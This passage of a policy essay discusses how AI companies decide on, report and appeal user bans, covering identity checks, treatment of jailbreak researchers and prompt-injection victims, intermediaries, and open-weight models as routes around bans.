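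The age of the conversation also matters. A threat to act next week may be urgent when the user makes it but be weak evidence of danger a year later. Reviewers should check whether a risk still exists and read anything the person has written since. They could begin with recent cases that fell just short of the old threshold. To find these cases, the company would have to record why it decided against each referral.

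David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for a national threshold above which AI companies must alert the police (Fortune, 2026). The Canadian law professor Michael Geist favours requiring more openness from AI companies over having them report more users, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). The two ideas are partly compatible, since a national threshold would be easier to judge if companies published how many people they reported and how many of those reports proved useful.

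The companies mostly set their own thresholds. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who make money from safety systems are examining them.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

An athlete can normally respond to a charge before a panel decides whether they broke the rules, although a provisional suspension may come first. AI companies often close the account first and consider an appeal afterwards. Acting this quickly makes sense if someone is using a model to attack a hospital, but it is harder to justify when the suspicious conversation is a year old.

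From July 2026, Anthropic could ask some users for an identity document and a selfie as part of an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that this applies to a small group whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. Honest users may welcome the chance to keep their accounts, but they have to hand over sensitive data. Some users have criticised the rules of Persona, an identity-verification company, on how long it keeps such data.

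An identity check can reveal facts that count against a user who has done nothing harmful. In October, users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified themselves with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

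Since 12 November, Anthropic's policy has tied access to where users are and who owns their company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others kept theirs. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026), and access returned about two weeks later. Honest users will have less reason to cooperate with identity checks if they come to expect that they may lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to misuse.

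Researchers are at particular risk because testing a model's defences can look the same as attacking them. Redwood's plan would permanently ban anyone reviewers caught attempting a jailbreak, except approved testers. That might deter attackers, but it would also discourage independent researchers from finding and reporting weaknesses. Sport rewards dopers who reveal methods that its tests miss. An AI company could at least protect researchers who report a jailbreak promptly and don't use it to cause harm.

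Victims of stolen keys and prompt injection can also look like offenders, as can someone who pastes threats they have received into a chat and asks how to respond. Trained staff at OpenAI read flagged conversations in context because the company's automated systems may not fully capture the user's intent.

To contest a ban, a user needs to know which rule the company believes they broke and roughly when. The company can give this information without explaining how its detector works. Such an explanation might help offenders avoid detection. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services that host users' content to give reasons when they close an account for breaking their terms. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that only some aspects of its Claude.ai service fall within the Act's scope.

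### Resellers, rival companies and open-weight models

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends Claude a prompt, including people who reach it through a cloud provider, an authorised reseller or another company's product. But Anthropic may see only the intermediary business's account, and closing it to stop one offender would also cut off honest users. The business could give each user a lasting code that doesn't reveal their name, so that Anthropic could ask it to block only the offender.

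A banned user can also go to another AI company, just as a banned athlete could switch sports if each sport ran its own system of bans. The ban then hinders the user only as far as the other company's model is worse for the task. It may stop an attacker if no other model can do the task, but it is an inconvenience if several others are equally good.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give banned users a more lasting way around a ban because no company can close their account. Redwood says its approach does nothing to prevent misuse of these models. If the best open-weight model reaches a dangerous capability six months after a company's restricted model, a ban delays a patient attacker by at most about six months. Redwood therefore argues that developers shouldn't release the weights of models that make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until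 defences against such weapons are strong enough.
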